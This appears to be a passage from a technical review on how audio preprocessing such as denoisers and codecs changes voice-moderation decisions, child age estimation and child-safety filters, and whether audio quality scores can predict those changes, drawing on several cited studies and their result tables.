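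No study has measured such differences in moderation decisions, but several have measured them in transcription. In *Navigating Speech Enhancement for Real-Time MRI*, Denoiser widened the gap in word error rate between native English speakers and other speakers with all three recognisers. The other two enhancers had mixed effects on the same gap:

| Recogniser | Before enhancement | PASE | RE-USE |
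|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR | 4.5 points | 3.9 points | 2.7 points |
| Whisper | 4.4 points | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
| Cohere | 2.7 points | 3.3 points | 2.5 points |

RE-USE narrowed the gap with two recognisers but widened it with Whisper. The smallest changes may be chance.

In *DENOASR*, Rai, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024) found similarly mixed results when they compared men and women in four speech datasets. Before denoising, the gap between their median word error rates averaged 2.28 points with Whisper and 2.68 with another recogniser, NeMo. The denoiser MetricGAN+ left the gap almost unchanged with Whisper, at 2.30, but widened it to 3.88 with NeMo. Another denoiser, Demucs, combined with a filter that removes low frequencies, narrowed the gap to 1.71 with Whisper and 2.28 with NeMo. These results show that some denoising reduces bias, although Fela and Mowlaee cite the work as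 evidence that denoising amplifies it.

The gap in error rates between groups can narrow because recognition has become worse for everyone. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) tested nine recognisers on damaged audio. When 30% of the audio was masked, the relative gaps between ethnic groups shrank for every recogniser because error rates were very high for all groups. Damage can also shift errors from one group to another. In a test with large amounts of silence in the audio, Whisper's word error rate fell from 19.2% to 14.5% for speakers with Indian accents but rose from 7.7% to 30.4% for those with accents from England. These tests did not include denoising, but they show that error rates before processing may not predict which group processing will hurt.

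False flags can also depend on whether a speaker mentions a demographic group. Bell and colleagues compared two versions of a toxicity classifier, one given audio and a transcript and the other given only the transcript. The transcript-only version raised more false alarms on clips that mentioned a demographic group than on other clips, while the version with audio raised fewer. Transcription errors were not the main cause. If processing made the audio less informative, a classifier that uses both might rely more on the words and wrongly flag more people for mentioning a group. This is an inference, and Bell and colleagues describe their comparison as exploratory.

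### Appeals and human review

On some platforms, most decisions take effect before anyone has heard the audio. TikTok removed about 112 million violating items in six months, 93.8% of them without human review, according to figures from its European transparency report cited by Ye and colleagues. These figures cover all kinds of content, not just speech. In such a system, a person may listen to a clip only after a user appeals or reports it, and the outcome can then depend on which copy of the audio the reviewer hears.

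Suppose a player says "I'll call you tonight", and a denoiser on the platform's server distorts "call" so that the transcript reads "kill". A reviewer who hears the audio from before denoising can clear the player at once, but one who hears the denoised audio while reading the transcript may also hear "kill" and reject the appeal. Without access to the earlier audio, the player would have no way to show what went wrong.

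The opposite error affects the player being targeted. If someone says "I'll kill you", the denoiser may change the audio the classifier receives to "I'll call you", while the targeted player hears the original threat. If that player reports it, a reviewer who has only the denoised copy may find nothing wrong.

If a reviewer hears the unprocessed clip without knowing that the classifier received a denoised version, the reviewer may correctly overturn the decision but record it as a classifier error. The team could then retrain the classifier on the unprocessed clip, which it might already classify correctly, and leave the denoiser in place.

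When the speaker's phone processes the audio, the platform may never receive an unprocessed copy. The copy it receives from the phone is then the closest available record of what the speaker said. To judge the effect on another player, the reviewer needs the audio that reached that player, which may also be missing packets or contain speech that the decoder generated.

A reversal on appeal does not prove that processing changed the decision, because people often disagree about the same audio. In Bell and colleagues' study, all three annotators initially agreed on whether a clip was toxic only 66% of the time. After discussion, 48 of the 1,954 clips still had no clear answer. Some of these were cut off mid-sentence, because the clips lasted only two to eight seconds. A reviewer who hears only the segment the classifier scored may face the same problem. But many clips that seemed ambiguous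 became clearer when the annotators discussed them with the original audio. Bell and colleagues recommend that annotators judge the sound first and not rely on the transcript.

Appeals also give a one-sided picture of a denoiser's effects, because people appeal only when they are flagged. In the worked example, appeals could uncover the 4,000 new false flags but none of the 2,000 harmful clips that now pass. Reports from other players could reveal some of those clips, provided that the reviewer hears a copy in which the harm is still audible.

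## Child-safety filters and the child's voice

A platform can use the sound of a child's voice in three ways. It can estimate whether a speaker is under an age limit, for example to keep a nine-year-old out of a chat room for teenagers. It can detect that a speaker is a child, without estimating an age, and switch on stricter safeguards. It can look for a harmful combination, such as a child's voice with sexual content, on a service where adults are allowed to discuss the same subject.

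An age check that mistakes a child for an adult lets the child into a service meant for adults. If it mistakes an adult for a child, it may lock the adult out of that service or let them into one meant for children. A filter for harmful combinations of a child's voice and certain content fails to flag a clip if it misses either one.

### Cues to a speaker's age

Children have short vocal cords, which give them a high pitch. A seven-year-old's voice is often between 250 and 300 Hz, compared with about 200 Hz for a woman and 120 Hz for a man. Children also have a short vocal tract (the throat and mouth), which raises its resonances, the frequencies it strengthens. In a rough model, the tract is a tube of length *L*, closed at one end, and its resonances are

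*F*ₙ = (2*n* − 1)*c* / 4*L*,

where *c* is the speed of sound, about 350 metres per second in warm air. A man's tract of 17.5 cm has resonances at 500, 1,500, 2,500 and 3,500 Hz. A child's tract of 12 cm has them at about 730, 2,190, 3,650 and 5,100 Hz. A telephone codec that carries nothing above 4 kHz therefore keeps the man's first four resonances but only the child's first three. Pitch survives better, because the voice also contains multiples of its pitch, and many of those are below 4 kHz.

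Timing is another cue to a child's age. In *Phone Duration Modeling for Speaker Age Estimation in Children*, Shivakumar, Bishop and colleagues (2021) used the duration of each speech sound to estimate the ages of children from kindergarten to tenth grade. Vocabulary and sentence structure also change with age, and they are the main cues left in a transcript.

| Cue | In young children | Processing that can alter it |
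|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Higher | A wrong sample rate; a generative enhancer that changes the voice |
| Resonances | Higher | Denoising, narrowband codecs, a wrong sample rate |
| Timing | Longer speech sounds | Removal of pauses, replacement of lost packets, a wrong sample rate |
| Vocabulary and grammar | Simpler | Anything that causes transcription errors; cutting speech into short clips |

Correct resampling leaves every frequency below half the new sample rate almost unchanged, but labelling a file with the wrong sample rate distorts the voice much more. If software processes audio sampled 16,000 times a second as if the rate were 8,000, the audio plays at half speed. A child's pitch of 260 Hz becomes 130 Hz, close to a man's, and the resonances also fall by half.

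Denoising can make resonances easier or harder to measure. *Navigating Speech Enhancement for Real-Time MRI* mixed four adults' speech with scanner noise much louder than their voices, then tested three enhancers on it. Measurements of the lowest resonance were off by more than 30% for 79% of the time before enhancement and 15% to 19% of the time afterwards. For the third resonance, Denoiser increased the share of time with errors that large from 12% to 16%, while the other two enhancers reduced it to 8%.

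The evidence on codecs is even less direct. *InterBias-SV* (2026) tested speaker verification, which checks whether two recordings come from the same person. In its youngest age group, 12 models had an average equal error rate of 11.1% on clean speech, 11.4% after Opus and 12.1% after the telephone codec G.711. These small increases suggest that compression preserves most of what identifies a voice, but the test did not involve estimating age.

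### Estimating age from speech

In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) tested whether general-purpose audio models can tell that a child is under 13. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, and OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio Preview, which OpenAI replaced with gpt-audio during the research. All of them process audio without transcribing it first.

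The recordings came from two collections of American English. In the first, 28 children aged 5 to 10 spoke to a voice assistant. Stewart and colleagues used clips of about six seconds from it in three studies, one each on scripted speech, spontaneous speech, and scripted speech under nine acoustic conditions. The second contains classroom speech by pupils aged roughly 8 to 11, and they chose 250 of these pupils at random for two more studies. One used clips of about 30 seconds, and the other used the same clips cut to six seconds. Both of these studies also gave the models written transcripts.

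For each clip, the researchers asked whether the speaker was over 13, whether the speaker was over 18, and how old the speaker was. They asked each question three times. Every child was under 13, so any "yes" was an error. No regulation sets an acceptable error rate, so they chose their own limits of 5% for the first question and 1% for the second.

| Speech | Model | Answers "over 13" | Children misjudged at least once | Children misjudged on most answers | Answers "over 18" |
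|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted, 6 s | Gemini | 3.6% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Scripted, 6 s | Nemotron | 23.8% | 50.0% | 17.9% | 12.0% |
| Spontaneous, 6 s | Gemini | 9.5% | 14.3% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| Spontaneous, 6 s | Nemotron | 39.5% | 64.3% | 35.7% | 22.5% |
| Nine acoustic conditions, 6 s | Gemini | 6.1% | 67.9% | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| Nine acoustic conditions, 6 s | Nemotron | 17.4% | 82.1% | 3.6% | 9.3% |
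| Classroom, 30 s | Gemini | 11.6% | 23.1% | 9.5% | 1.5% |
| Classroom, 30 s | GPT-4o | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Classroom, 30 s | Nemotron | 5.0% | 12.0% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Classroom, 6 s | Gemini | 15.5% | 32.0% | 12.0% | 10.9% |
| Classroom, 6 s | GPT-4o | 42.5% | 48.5% | 38.0% | 40.0% |
| Classroom, 6 s | Nemotron | 29.7% | 48.4% | 29.6% | 16.0% |

The two columns about children refer to the over-13 question. Only three of the 12 combinations stayed within the 5% limit on that question, and two within the 1% limit on the other.

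Cutting the classroom clips from 30 seconds to six raised the error rate for every model. The size of GPT-4o's increase is uncertain because technical errors, refusals and unclear replies left only 259 usable answers from 750 attempts. Still, a platform that cuts speech into short segments before an age check may make the check less accurate, even if it doesn't otherwise alter the sound.

The models picked up some information about age. On the scripted clips, Gemini's average estimate for each child tended to rise with the child's true age (a correlation of 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). But its estimates were off by 1.5 years on average, while answering "seven" for every child would have been off by only 1.1 years.

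#### Background noise

For the nine acoustic conditions, Stewart and colleagues added noise 10 or 20 decibels quieter than the speech. The table shows the share of answers that judged a child to be older than each age.

| Condition | Gemini, over 13 | Gemini, over 18 | Nemotron, over 13 | Nemotron, over 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 3.7% | 3.6% | 19.0% | 13.1% |
| White noise, 10 dB | 7.1% | 2.4% | 16.7% | 7.2% |
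| Pink noise, 10 dB | 4.8% | 2.4% | 9.5% | 7.1% |
| Classroom, 20 dB | 6.0% | 10.7% | 20.5% | 9.5% |
| Classroom, 10 dB | 3.6% | 6.0% | 19.0% | 11.9% |
| Coffee shop, 20 dB | 2.4% | 2.4% | 15.5% | 6.0% |
| Coffee shop, 10 dB | 11.9% | 13.4% | 19.0% | 10.7% |
| City street, 20 dB | 7.1% | 6.0% | 16.7% | 6.0% |
| City street, 10 dB | 8.3% | 6.0% | 20.2% | 11.9% |

Noise had no consistent effect. Gemini made the most errors in the louder coffee-shop noise, while Nemotron made fewer over-13 errors in pink noise than without added noise. With only 28 children, the study could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% interval for Gemini's over-13 error rate was 0% to 9.9% without added noise and 4.8% to 20.2% in the louder coffee-shop noise, so the true rate could have stayed the same or more than doubled.

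#### Audio against transcript

The classroom studies compared audio with an accurate transcript of the same speech. The figures are the share of answers that put a child's age at over 13.

| Model | Audio, 30 s | Transcript, 30 s | Audio, 6 s | Transcript, 6 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.6% | 51.7% | 15.5% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o | 2.5% | 51.7% | 42.5% | 12.0% |
| Nemotron | 5.0% | 1.6% | 29.7% | 1.2% |

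Gemini was much more accurate with audio. Nemotron appears to do better with transcripts, but it answered "no" to nearly everything. When asked for an age based on the six-second transcripts, it estimated 22.4 years on average for these 8- to 11-year-olds. With 30-second clips, all three models gave lower and more realistic ages from audio than from transcripts. The difference was 2.2 years for Gemini, 1.0 for GPT-4o and 7.0 for Nemotron.

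A system that transcribes speech before checking age discards useful evidence in the sound of the speaker's voice. It also depends on automatic transcripts, and several studies cited in *ChildVox* (2026) found that speech recognisers trained on adults do substantially worse on children.

### Why one wrong pass matters

A child who fails an age check may try again. If the check wrongly passes a child with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one pass in *n* tries is

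1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

At an error rate of 5%, five tries give a chance of 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%.

A model tends to misjudge some children more than others, so repeated tries are not fully independent. In the study of nine acoustic conditions, Gemini answered the over-13 question 27 times for each child. With its error rate of 6.1% per try, the formula predicts that 82% of children would pass at least once. In fact, 67.9% did, which is still far above the rate for a single try.

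Gemini judged each of the 28 children correctly on most of those 27 answers, so a majority vote would have stopped them all. The same rule would have worked badly on the six-second classroom clips, where the three models misjudged between 12% and 38% of children on most answers. Voting helps when errors are random, but not when a model consistently mistakes a particular child for someone older.

Preprocessing could give a child more chances to pass a voice check. After failing, the child could turn on the phone's Voice Isolation setting or move to another room, then try again with different-sounding audio. If the platform accepts any single pass, it needs to measure how often children fail every attempt, as well as the error rate per clip.

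### Three silent failures

Stewart and colleagues also found three faults that produced no error message and did not change the format of the answers. An operator who checked only whether the system was running would have missed all three.

The first error was in the software that sent audio to Gemini. The software encodes each recording as base64 text before sending it, but an old version of Google's client library encoded it twice, so Gemini received an unreadable string instead of sound. It still gave an age for 70 of the 84 scripted clips, with explanations such as the resonant pitch of a mature adult voice. The children were aged 5 to 10, but the average estimate was 36.8 years. For one seven-year-old, the estimate was 48 with the old version of the library and 7 with a corrected one.

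The researchers spent months looking for the cause. They matched sample rates, denoised one collection and added noise to the other, but none of these changes moved the average estimate by more than two years. All those tests had used the same faulty library, so they are not evidence about the effect of denoising. The researchers found the fault by comparing the data sent under the two versions. The old version sent exactly four-thirds as many characters, as expected when base64 encoding is applied one time too many.

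The second failure came from a change of model. OpenAI retired GPT-4o Audio Preview in May 2026, and its successor, gpt-audio, refused both yes-or-no questions in all 924 attempts at each. It sometimes replied when prompted for an age, but only with a request for the clip the researchers had already sent. They could not tell whether the audio had reached the model. The old model had also refused most questions about the scripted clips, but almost none about the classroom recordings.

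When a model refuses to answer, the error rate depends on how the platform treats the speaker. On these recordings, gpt-audio has an error rate of 0% if the platform treats speakers without an answer as children and 100% if it treats them as adults. Neither figure measures whether the model can recognise a child. For GPT-4o on the six-second classroom clips, the over-13 error rate was 42.5% among valid answers, 14.7% if missing answers counted as "child" and 80.1% if they counted as "adult".

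The third failure was that models gave contradictory answers in 264 of 8,340 pairs (3.2%), classifying the same speaker as over 18 but not over 13. Nemotron's answers also depended on the form of the question. For clips of spontaneous speech, it classified the speaker as over 13 in 39.5% of its yes-or-no answers, but when asked for an age, it gave one over 13 for only 8.9% of the same clips.

Asking the model two questions can make its errors less harmful. Stewart and colleagues calculated what would happen if a platform passed speakers only when the model answered "yes" to the over-13 question and also estimated their age as at least 13. The error rate on audio fell below 3% in ten of the 12 combinations. For Nemotron on the six-second classroom clips, it was still 13.8%, and 23.6% of children passed at least once in three tries.

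The study tested only children under 13, so a model that answered "no" every time would have had a perfect score. The results cannot show how often the models misclassify adults or how they classify teenagers, who are the hardest group for an age limit of 18. The study also included no model built specifically for estimating age. A real platform might combine a voice check with account history or identity documents.

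### Detecting a child and acting on it

Telling a young child from an adult should be easier than deciding whether someone is 12 or 14. But a model that can detect a child's voice might not use that information.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VoxSafeBench*, tested models with 400 requests in English and Chinese that would be acceptable from an adult, such as how to use a power drill. A speech synthesiser read the requests in a child's voice. The researchers asked each model whether the speaker was a child or an adult. In a separate test, they checked whether the model's reply to the request took the child's voice into account by refusing or adding a warning.

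| Model | Recognised the child when asked | Took the child's voice into account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 90.0% | 0.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 87.4% | 49.3% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 83.1% | 39.5% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 57.5% | 0.0% |
| Kimi-Audio | 1.3% | 0.3% |

Human listeners recognised the child in 98.5% of clips. When Wang and colleagues added a written note that the speaker was a child, Gemini-3-Pro took the speaker's age into account in 85.0% of replies, up from 39.5% from the audio alone. The model could usually respond appropriately to a child, but often didn't when the voice was the only sign. The synthetic voices were deliberately easy to recognise, so the models might do worse with real children.

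If a model's decisions don't depend on whether the speaker sounds like a child, a denoiser that makes a child sound like an adult will not change them. The flip rate would be low, but only because the safeguard had never worked. A team should therefore run separate tests of whether the system detects a child's voice and what it does after detecting one.

Some voice labels come from processed audio. For example, the software that built the speech dataset *EMILIA2* (2026) separated voices from other sounds before labelling speakers as children or adults.

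### When a filter needs both voice and content

Kang and colleagues built AudioSafetyBench to test for harms that depend on more than words. It includes children's voices combined with sexual content, imitations of celebrities spreading false information, and harmful sounds without speech, such as gunfire. They based its categories on the published rules of more than 20 audio platforms. The English part has 13,535 clips, and translated versions of some of them cover 16 more languages. The benchmark also contains harmless clips with suspicious features, such as sensitive words in a safety lesson, to test for false positives.

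In their filter, AudioGuard, the direct audio classifier scores cues such as a child's voice, and the transcript-based classifier scores categories such as sexual content or harassment. A rule then combines the scores. For a child's voice with sexual content, it has the form

flag if *s*(child) ≥ *τ*₁ and *c*(sexual) ≥ *τ*₂,

where *s* and *c* are the two scores and *τ*₁ and *τ*₂ are their thresholds.

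Suppose a rule flags clips that score above 0.5 for both a child's voice and sexual content, and a clip scores 0.62 and 0.80. If a denoiser distorts the voice and lowers the first score to 0.45, the rule no longer flags the clip, even though every word is intact. The rule also fails if the denoiser preserves the voice but causes the decisive word to drop out of the transcript. In the first case, a separate rule against sexual content could still catch the clip, but perhaps with a milder penalty, and a service for adults might have no such rule.

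Small losses compound when a filter must detect both a child's voice and sexual speech. If each part detects its cue in 90% of harmful clips, and their errors are independent, the filter catches 81%. If preprocessing lowers both rates to 80%, the filter catches only 64%. Requiring both cues reduces false flags, since a child talking about homework or an adult talking about sex does not trigger the filter.

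On the benchmark's speech clips, AudioGuard judged both voice and content correctly 83.2% of the time, compared with 35.7% for Gemini 3 and 28.9% for GPT-Audio. It judged the text part correctly on 93.6% of clips and the sound part on 83.2%, so most of its errors involved the voice. These figures cover celebrity voices as well as children's. They should also be read with some caution because the results reported for another set of clips are inconsistent, with both parts judged correctly in 89.0% of clips but the sound part in only 79.0%.

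Preprocessing that shifts scores could lower accuracy more than noise does. Adding background noise, sometimes overlapping the speech, lowered AudioGuard's accuracy on the speech clips from 83.2% to 79.3%. Preprocessing that reduced every score by 0.2 would have the same effect as raising both thresholds by 0.2. Raising them from 0.5 to 0.7 lowered accuracy to 74.3%, and raising them to 0.9 lowered it to 33.2%.

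A rule of this kind also misses much grooming, in which the adult often says the harmful words and the child says very little. If the platform receives each player's microphone audio separately, the adult's clip contains the harmful words but no child's voice. The filter would have to combine evidence from both players, and it could still fail if voice activity detection had dropped the child's quiet replies.

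### Denoisers and children's speech

There is very little evidence on how denoising affects children's speech, and no published study measures how often denoising changes the decisions of a child-voice detector or a filter for harmful combinations.

*Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) argues that enhancers trained on adult speech would probably treat most infant sounds as noise without further training. This is a prediction rather than a measured result, and it may apply less to a seven-year-old in a game, who sounds much more like an adult than a baby does. The paper also reports that earlier attempts to enhance home recordings of young children brought little benefit in tasks such as counting the words adults spoke.

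For older children, the MRI study included only 11 speakers, and enhancement improved or worsened their transcripts depending on the enhancer and the speech recogniser. Age estimates are also hard to test because the estimators may not work on children. The models tried in *Child-Centric Voice Anonymization in Single and Multi-Speaker Speech via Domain-Adapted SSL Models* (2026) performed so poorly on children's recordings that the researchers relied on human listeners to judge how old the processed voices sounded.

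A team cannot assume that a denoiser tested on adults' speech is safe to run before a child-safety filter. The team needs to test it on recordings of real children, with their parents' consent, and carefully control where those recordings go. Stewart and colleagues found that one online service had kept the children's recordings they uploaded, although its responses didn't indicate this, and they had the files deleted.

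## Whether audio quality scores can guarantee unchanged decisions

No existing audio quality score can guarantee that preprocessing will leave a classifier's decisions unchanged, so a high score alone does not justify accepting a preprocessing method. Some scores still help to compare methods. Computing a score requires no labels and no classifier, which is useful because recordings of harmful speech are hard to collect, and recordings of children are even harder.

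A team might want to use an audio quality score in three ways. The score could rank processing methods, if methods with better average scores change fewer of the classifier's decisions. It could predict which clips will get a different decision after processing with a single method. It could also serve as a certificate, which guarantees that processing doesn't change the decision for any clip above a certain score. A score that ranks methods well can still be useless as a certificate, because the ranking relies on averages and a certificate must hold for every clip above the threshold.

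### What the scores measure

PESQ predicts how listeners would rate a processed recording by comparing it with the clean reference. De Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024) describe the steps in *The PESQetarian*. PESQ matches the levels of the two recordings and aligns them in time. It then converts both to a representation based on human hearing, adds up the differences and turns the total into a rating. An unaltered recording scores about 4.6.

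The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which sets telephone standards, designed PESQ for narrowband calls and codecs. ITU deleted the standard, *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* (2001), as out of date in January 2024. It now refers users to the successor, POLQA, defined in *Perceptual objective listening quality prediction* (2018), which ITU lists as in force. Researchers still use PESQ widely, but its guidelines call for at least 3.2 seconds of active speech in the reference recording, and many insults are shorter.

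*An Algorithm for Intelligibility Prediction of Time–Frequency Weighted Noisy Speech* (Taal, Hendriks and colleagues, 2011) introduced STOI, which predicts how much of the speech listeners would understand. STOI cuts the clean and processed recordings into segments of about 0.4 seconds and measures how closely the rise and fall of loudness matches in each frequency band. The score is the average of these measurements, so identical recordings score 1.

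SI-SDR does not model hearing. It compares the two recordings sample by sample:

SI-SDR = 10 log₁₀(‖*αs*‖² / ‖*αs* − *ŝ*‖²).

Here *s* is the clean recording, *ŝ* is the processed one, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared samples. The factor *α* scales the clean recording to match the processed one as closely as possible. At an SI-SDR of 10 decibels, the error has a tenth of the power of the speech. *SDR* (2018) notes that SI-SDR does not count a change in loudness as an error. It would therefore miss a 6-decibel drop in level, which changed 5.5% of a sound classifier's predictions in tests by Bedmutha and colleagues.

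SI-SDR also penalises changes that no listener would notice. At 16,000 samples a second, delaying a 1 kHz tone by four samples shifts it by a quarter of a cycle. The delayed tone sounds the same but has zero correlation with the original, so its SI-SDR is minus infinity. *Voice Signal Processing for Machine Learning. The Case of Speaker Isolation* (2024) adds that a very short distortion can dominate the score for a whole recording.

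Reference-free opinion predictors, such as UTMOS, NISQA, DNSMOS, DistillMOS and SQUIM-MOS, need only the processed recording. This makes them attractive for live moderation, where no clean reference exists. Most are neural networks trained to predict the average rating from listeners, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. *Navigating Speech Enhancement for Real-Time MRI*, which used four such predictors, cautions that nobody has established whether they work on children's speech.

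### Ranking processing methods

*Perceptually Better, Semantically Worse* reports quality scores for the voice commands whose flip rates it measured. The table gives the average score (higher is better) and the flip rate with Whisper for each version of the recordings.

| Version | PESQ | STOI | SI-SDR | SQUIM-MOS | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverberation, then reduced | 2.43 | 0.71 | −23.0 dB | 3.94 | 10.8% |
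| Noise | 1.76 | 0.87 | 10.0 dB | 3.77 | 13.5% |
| Noise, then MetricGAN+ | 1.94 | 0.80 | 4.2 dB | 3.87 | 31.8% |
| Echo, then cancellation | 1.53 | 0.47 | −26.1 dB | 3.92 | 40.4% |
| Echo | 1.11 | 0.52 | −5.0 dB | 3.69 | 83.6% |

PESQ ranks the five versions almost correctly. Its only error is to score MetricGAN+ output above untreated noisy audio, but an operator deciding whether to denoise would need that comparison. MetricGAN+ was trained to maximise PESQ, which may explain the error.

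An operator would also need to decide whether to cancel echo. None of the four measures in the table indicates the better option for both echo and noise. PESQ and SQUIM-MOS scores rise with both echo cancellation and denoising, although leaving the noise in is better. STOI and SI-SDR scores fall with both, although cancelling the echo is better. A fifth measure in the study, the plain signal-to-noise ratio, indicates the better option in both cases, but it is worst for the dereverberated clips, whose classifications flipped least often.

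Fela and Mowlaee attribute the low scores for echo cancellation to how the canceller suppresses the loudspeaker's voice. It adjusts the level and phase of the signal, which SI-SDR counts as severe distortion. STOI assumes a simpler kind of distortion than the canceller produces. The adjustments affect a speech recogniser much less than whether the recording contains the right person's voice.

#### Comparing codecs

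Quality scores work better for comparing methods of the same kind. In *How Robust Are Neural Audio Codecs for African Speech?*, Okocha and Grant (2026) compressed recordings with seven neural codecs at various settings, then measured Whisper's word error rate and a speaker verification system's equal error rate. The table shows how closely each quality score's ranking of the codecs matched their ranking by errors. A correlation of −1 would mean that better scores always went with fewer errors, and 0 would mean no relationship. ViSQOL, like STOI, compares the recording with a clean reference.

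| Errors measured | ViSQOL | STOI | NISQA | UTMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, in conversations | −0.74 | −0.72 | −0.43 | −0.26 |
| Speakers, in conversations | −0.57 | −0.54 | −0.46 | 0.15 |
| Speakers, in spoken names | −0.93 | −0.89 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Speakers, in multilingual speech | −0.93 | −0.93 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

The two measures that use a clean reference ranked the codecs well. The reference-free predictors did not, and on names and multilingual speech they tended to give better scores to codecs that caused more errors. For conversations, NISQA, one of these predictors, gave its highest score to a version of the codec WavTokenizer that raised Whisper's word error rate from 17.3% to 68.5%. On spoken names, NISQA gave the compressed recordings a higher average score than the originals.

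None of the results involves moderation. The codecs in this test also ranged from nearly harmless to destructive, which makes them easier to rank. A team choosing between two good settings of one codec would find them harder to rank.

Even measures that use a clean reference can rank codecs differently. *Clean Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Provenance Robustness* (Shi, 2026) tested classifiers that identify which system produced a synthetic voice. On one collection, SI-SDR ranked MP3 at 8 kilobits per second fifth of 12 compression settings, while PESQ ranked it last. SI-SDR ranked the neural codec EnCodec at 3 kilobits per second last, while PESQ ranked it ninth. The MP3 setting did the most damage to a classifier based on the speech model WavLM, lowering its F1 score by 53.5 points out of 100, so an engineer who used SI-SDR to find the worst case would have missed it.

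PESQ would not have been a safe choice either, because the most harmful compression setting depended on the classifier. A second classifier, based on W2V2-BERT, lost the most with Opus at 6 kilobits per second. At 8 kilobits per second, it lost 30 points more than the WavLM classifier did on the same audio. A quality measure cannot predict such differences because it gives a compressed file the same score for every classifier.

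The effect on classifiers depends on the kind of damage as well as the amount. Shi used the codec results to fit a model that predicted performance loss from measures of audio fidelity, then applied it to other kinds of damage. Removing all frequencies above 4 kHz reduced performance by about 15 points more than the model predicted, while added noise reduced it by about 20 points less. A score limit chosen for denoisers may therefore not suit a telephone codec.

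### Predicting which clips flip

Across all five versions of the voice commands, clips with lower PESQ scores tend to flip more often (correlation −0.467), but most of this relationship comes from differences between the versions. Little of it remains among clips that went through the same processing.

For example, suppose a measure gave every noisy clip a score of 1.8 and every clip with untreated echo a score of 1.1. The flip rate is 13.5% for noisy clips and 83.6% for clips with untreated echo, so with equal numbers of each, the score would have a correlation of −0.70 with flips. But it could not be used to identify which noisy clips flip, because all noisy clips would have the same score.

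*Perceptually Better, Semantically Worse* therefore also reports correlations within each version. It then splits each version's clips at the median PESQ score and compares the halves.

| Version | PESQ correlation with flips | STOI correlation with flips | Flip rate, above median PESQ | Flip rate, below median PESQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverberation, then reduced | −0.04 | −0.07 | 10.0% | 11.6% |
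| Noise | −0.08 | −0.11 | 11.4% | 15.6% |
| Noise, then MetricGAN+ | −0.26 | −0.34 | 22.1% | 41.6% |
| Echo, then cancellation | −0.20 | −0.23 | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| Echo | −0.05 | −0.19 | 82.3% | 85.0% |

The strongest correlation across all six measures and all versions is −0.34, for STOI after MetricGAN+. The correlation for SQUIM-MOS, the only measure that predicts listener opinion, never exceeds 0.10 in magnitude. SQUIM-MOS is therefore nearly useless for spotting flips in live audio, where PESQ and STOI cannot be computed because there is no clean reference.

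#### A quality gate

Filtering denoised clips by PESQ score can reduce decision flips but does not eliminate them. Keeping only the MetricGAN+ clips that score above the median lowers the flip rate from 31.8% to 22.1%. This discards half of the clips, and 58.4% of the discarded clips had kept their original decision.

The gate does not make denoising a better choice than leaving the noise in. The rejected clips still need a decision, so the team could send the classifier their noisy originals. If those flip at the average rate for noisy clips, 13.5%, the flip rate for the whole system is

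(22.1% + 13.5%) / 2 = 17.8%.

That is higher than the 13.5% without denoising. The true figure could be somewhat different because the study does not report results for the noisy originals of the rejected clips.

A stricter quality limit might let through fewer changed decisions, but it would reject even more clips. The right limit would also depend on the processing. With untreated echo, the decision changed for 82.3% of clips in the better-scoring half, because a loud, clear voice from the loudspeaker had replaced the user's. After dereverberation, the decision stayed the same for 88.4% of clips in the worse-scoring half, so a limit that rejected that half would mostly discard clips unnecessarily.

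A file's quality score cannot determine whether its decision flips, even within one kind of processing. The same MetricGAN+ files had a flip rate of 31.8% with Whisper and 47.4% with wav2vec2. Each file had the same PESQ score in both tests, so many files must have flipped with one recogniser but not the other.

### High scores for bad audio

Opinion predictors can give high ratings to speech with no meaning. In *Are These Even Words?*, de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2025) used a generative model to produce speech in a given person's voice without specifying any words, which resulted in fluent gibberish with good sound quality. Neither DistillMOS nor UTMOSv2 (a newer version of UTMOS) could distinguish it from real TED talk recordings.

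The researchers also tested systems that generate speech from silent video of a person's lips. Listeners transcribed 125 of the resulting clips, and their word error rate, which measured how much of the original speech was still intelligible, had a correlation of only 0.01 with the DistillMOS score. On ordinary noisy speech, the score had a correlation of 0.77 with the share of speech sounds that a recogniser got wrong. A team that had checked DistillMOS only on noisy speech could therefore be badly misled after switching to a generative enhancer.

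The most successful method of detecting the errors on those 125 clips transcribed the audio automatically and used a language model to measure how improbable the text was. This measure had a correlation of 0.59 with the listeners' word error rate. The method would probably miss many of the errors that matter in moderation, because a wrong sentence can still be plausible, as when MetricGAN+ turned "Book me a train ticket" into "We're free to go".

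#### Enhancers that exploit the score

An enhancer can also learn to raise a score without improving the speech. In *The PESQetarian*, de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues trained an enhancer to maximise only PESQ. It raised the average score from 1.97 for noisy speech to 3.82, which would have been among the best results on that test set. But its output had an SI-SDR of −19.8 decibels, and ten audio experts rated samples of it as worse than the noisy recordings, probably because of the high-pitched sounds the enhancer added.

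An even simpler trick worked almost as well. Replacing the first sample of each noisy recording with one very large number, and changing nothing else, raised PESQ to 3.46. The large value distorted the step that matches the levels of the two recordings, so PESQ greatly underestimated the differences between them. The value itself did not count as a difference because PESQ multiplies the first sample by zero when it divides the recording into frames.

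These enhancers show that decisions can change despite good quality scores and stay the same despite poor ones. Listeners disliked the output of the PESQ-trained enhancer, but its word error rate was 8.5%, close to the 8.3% for noisy speech. A transcript-based classifier might have made nearly the same decisions on the enhanced and noisy speech.

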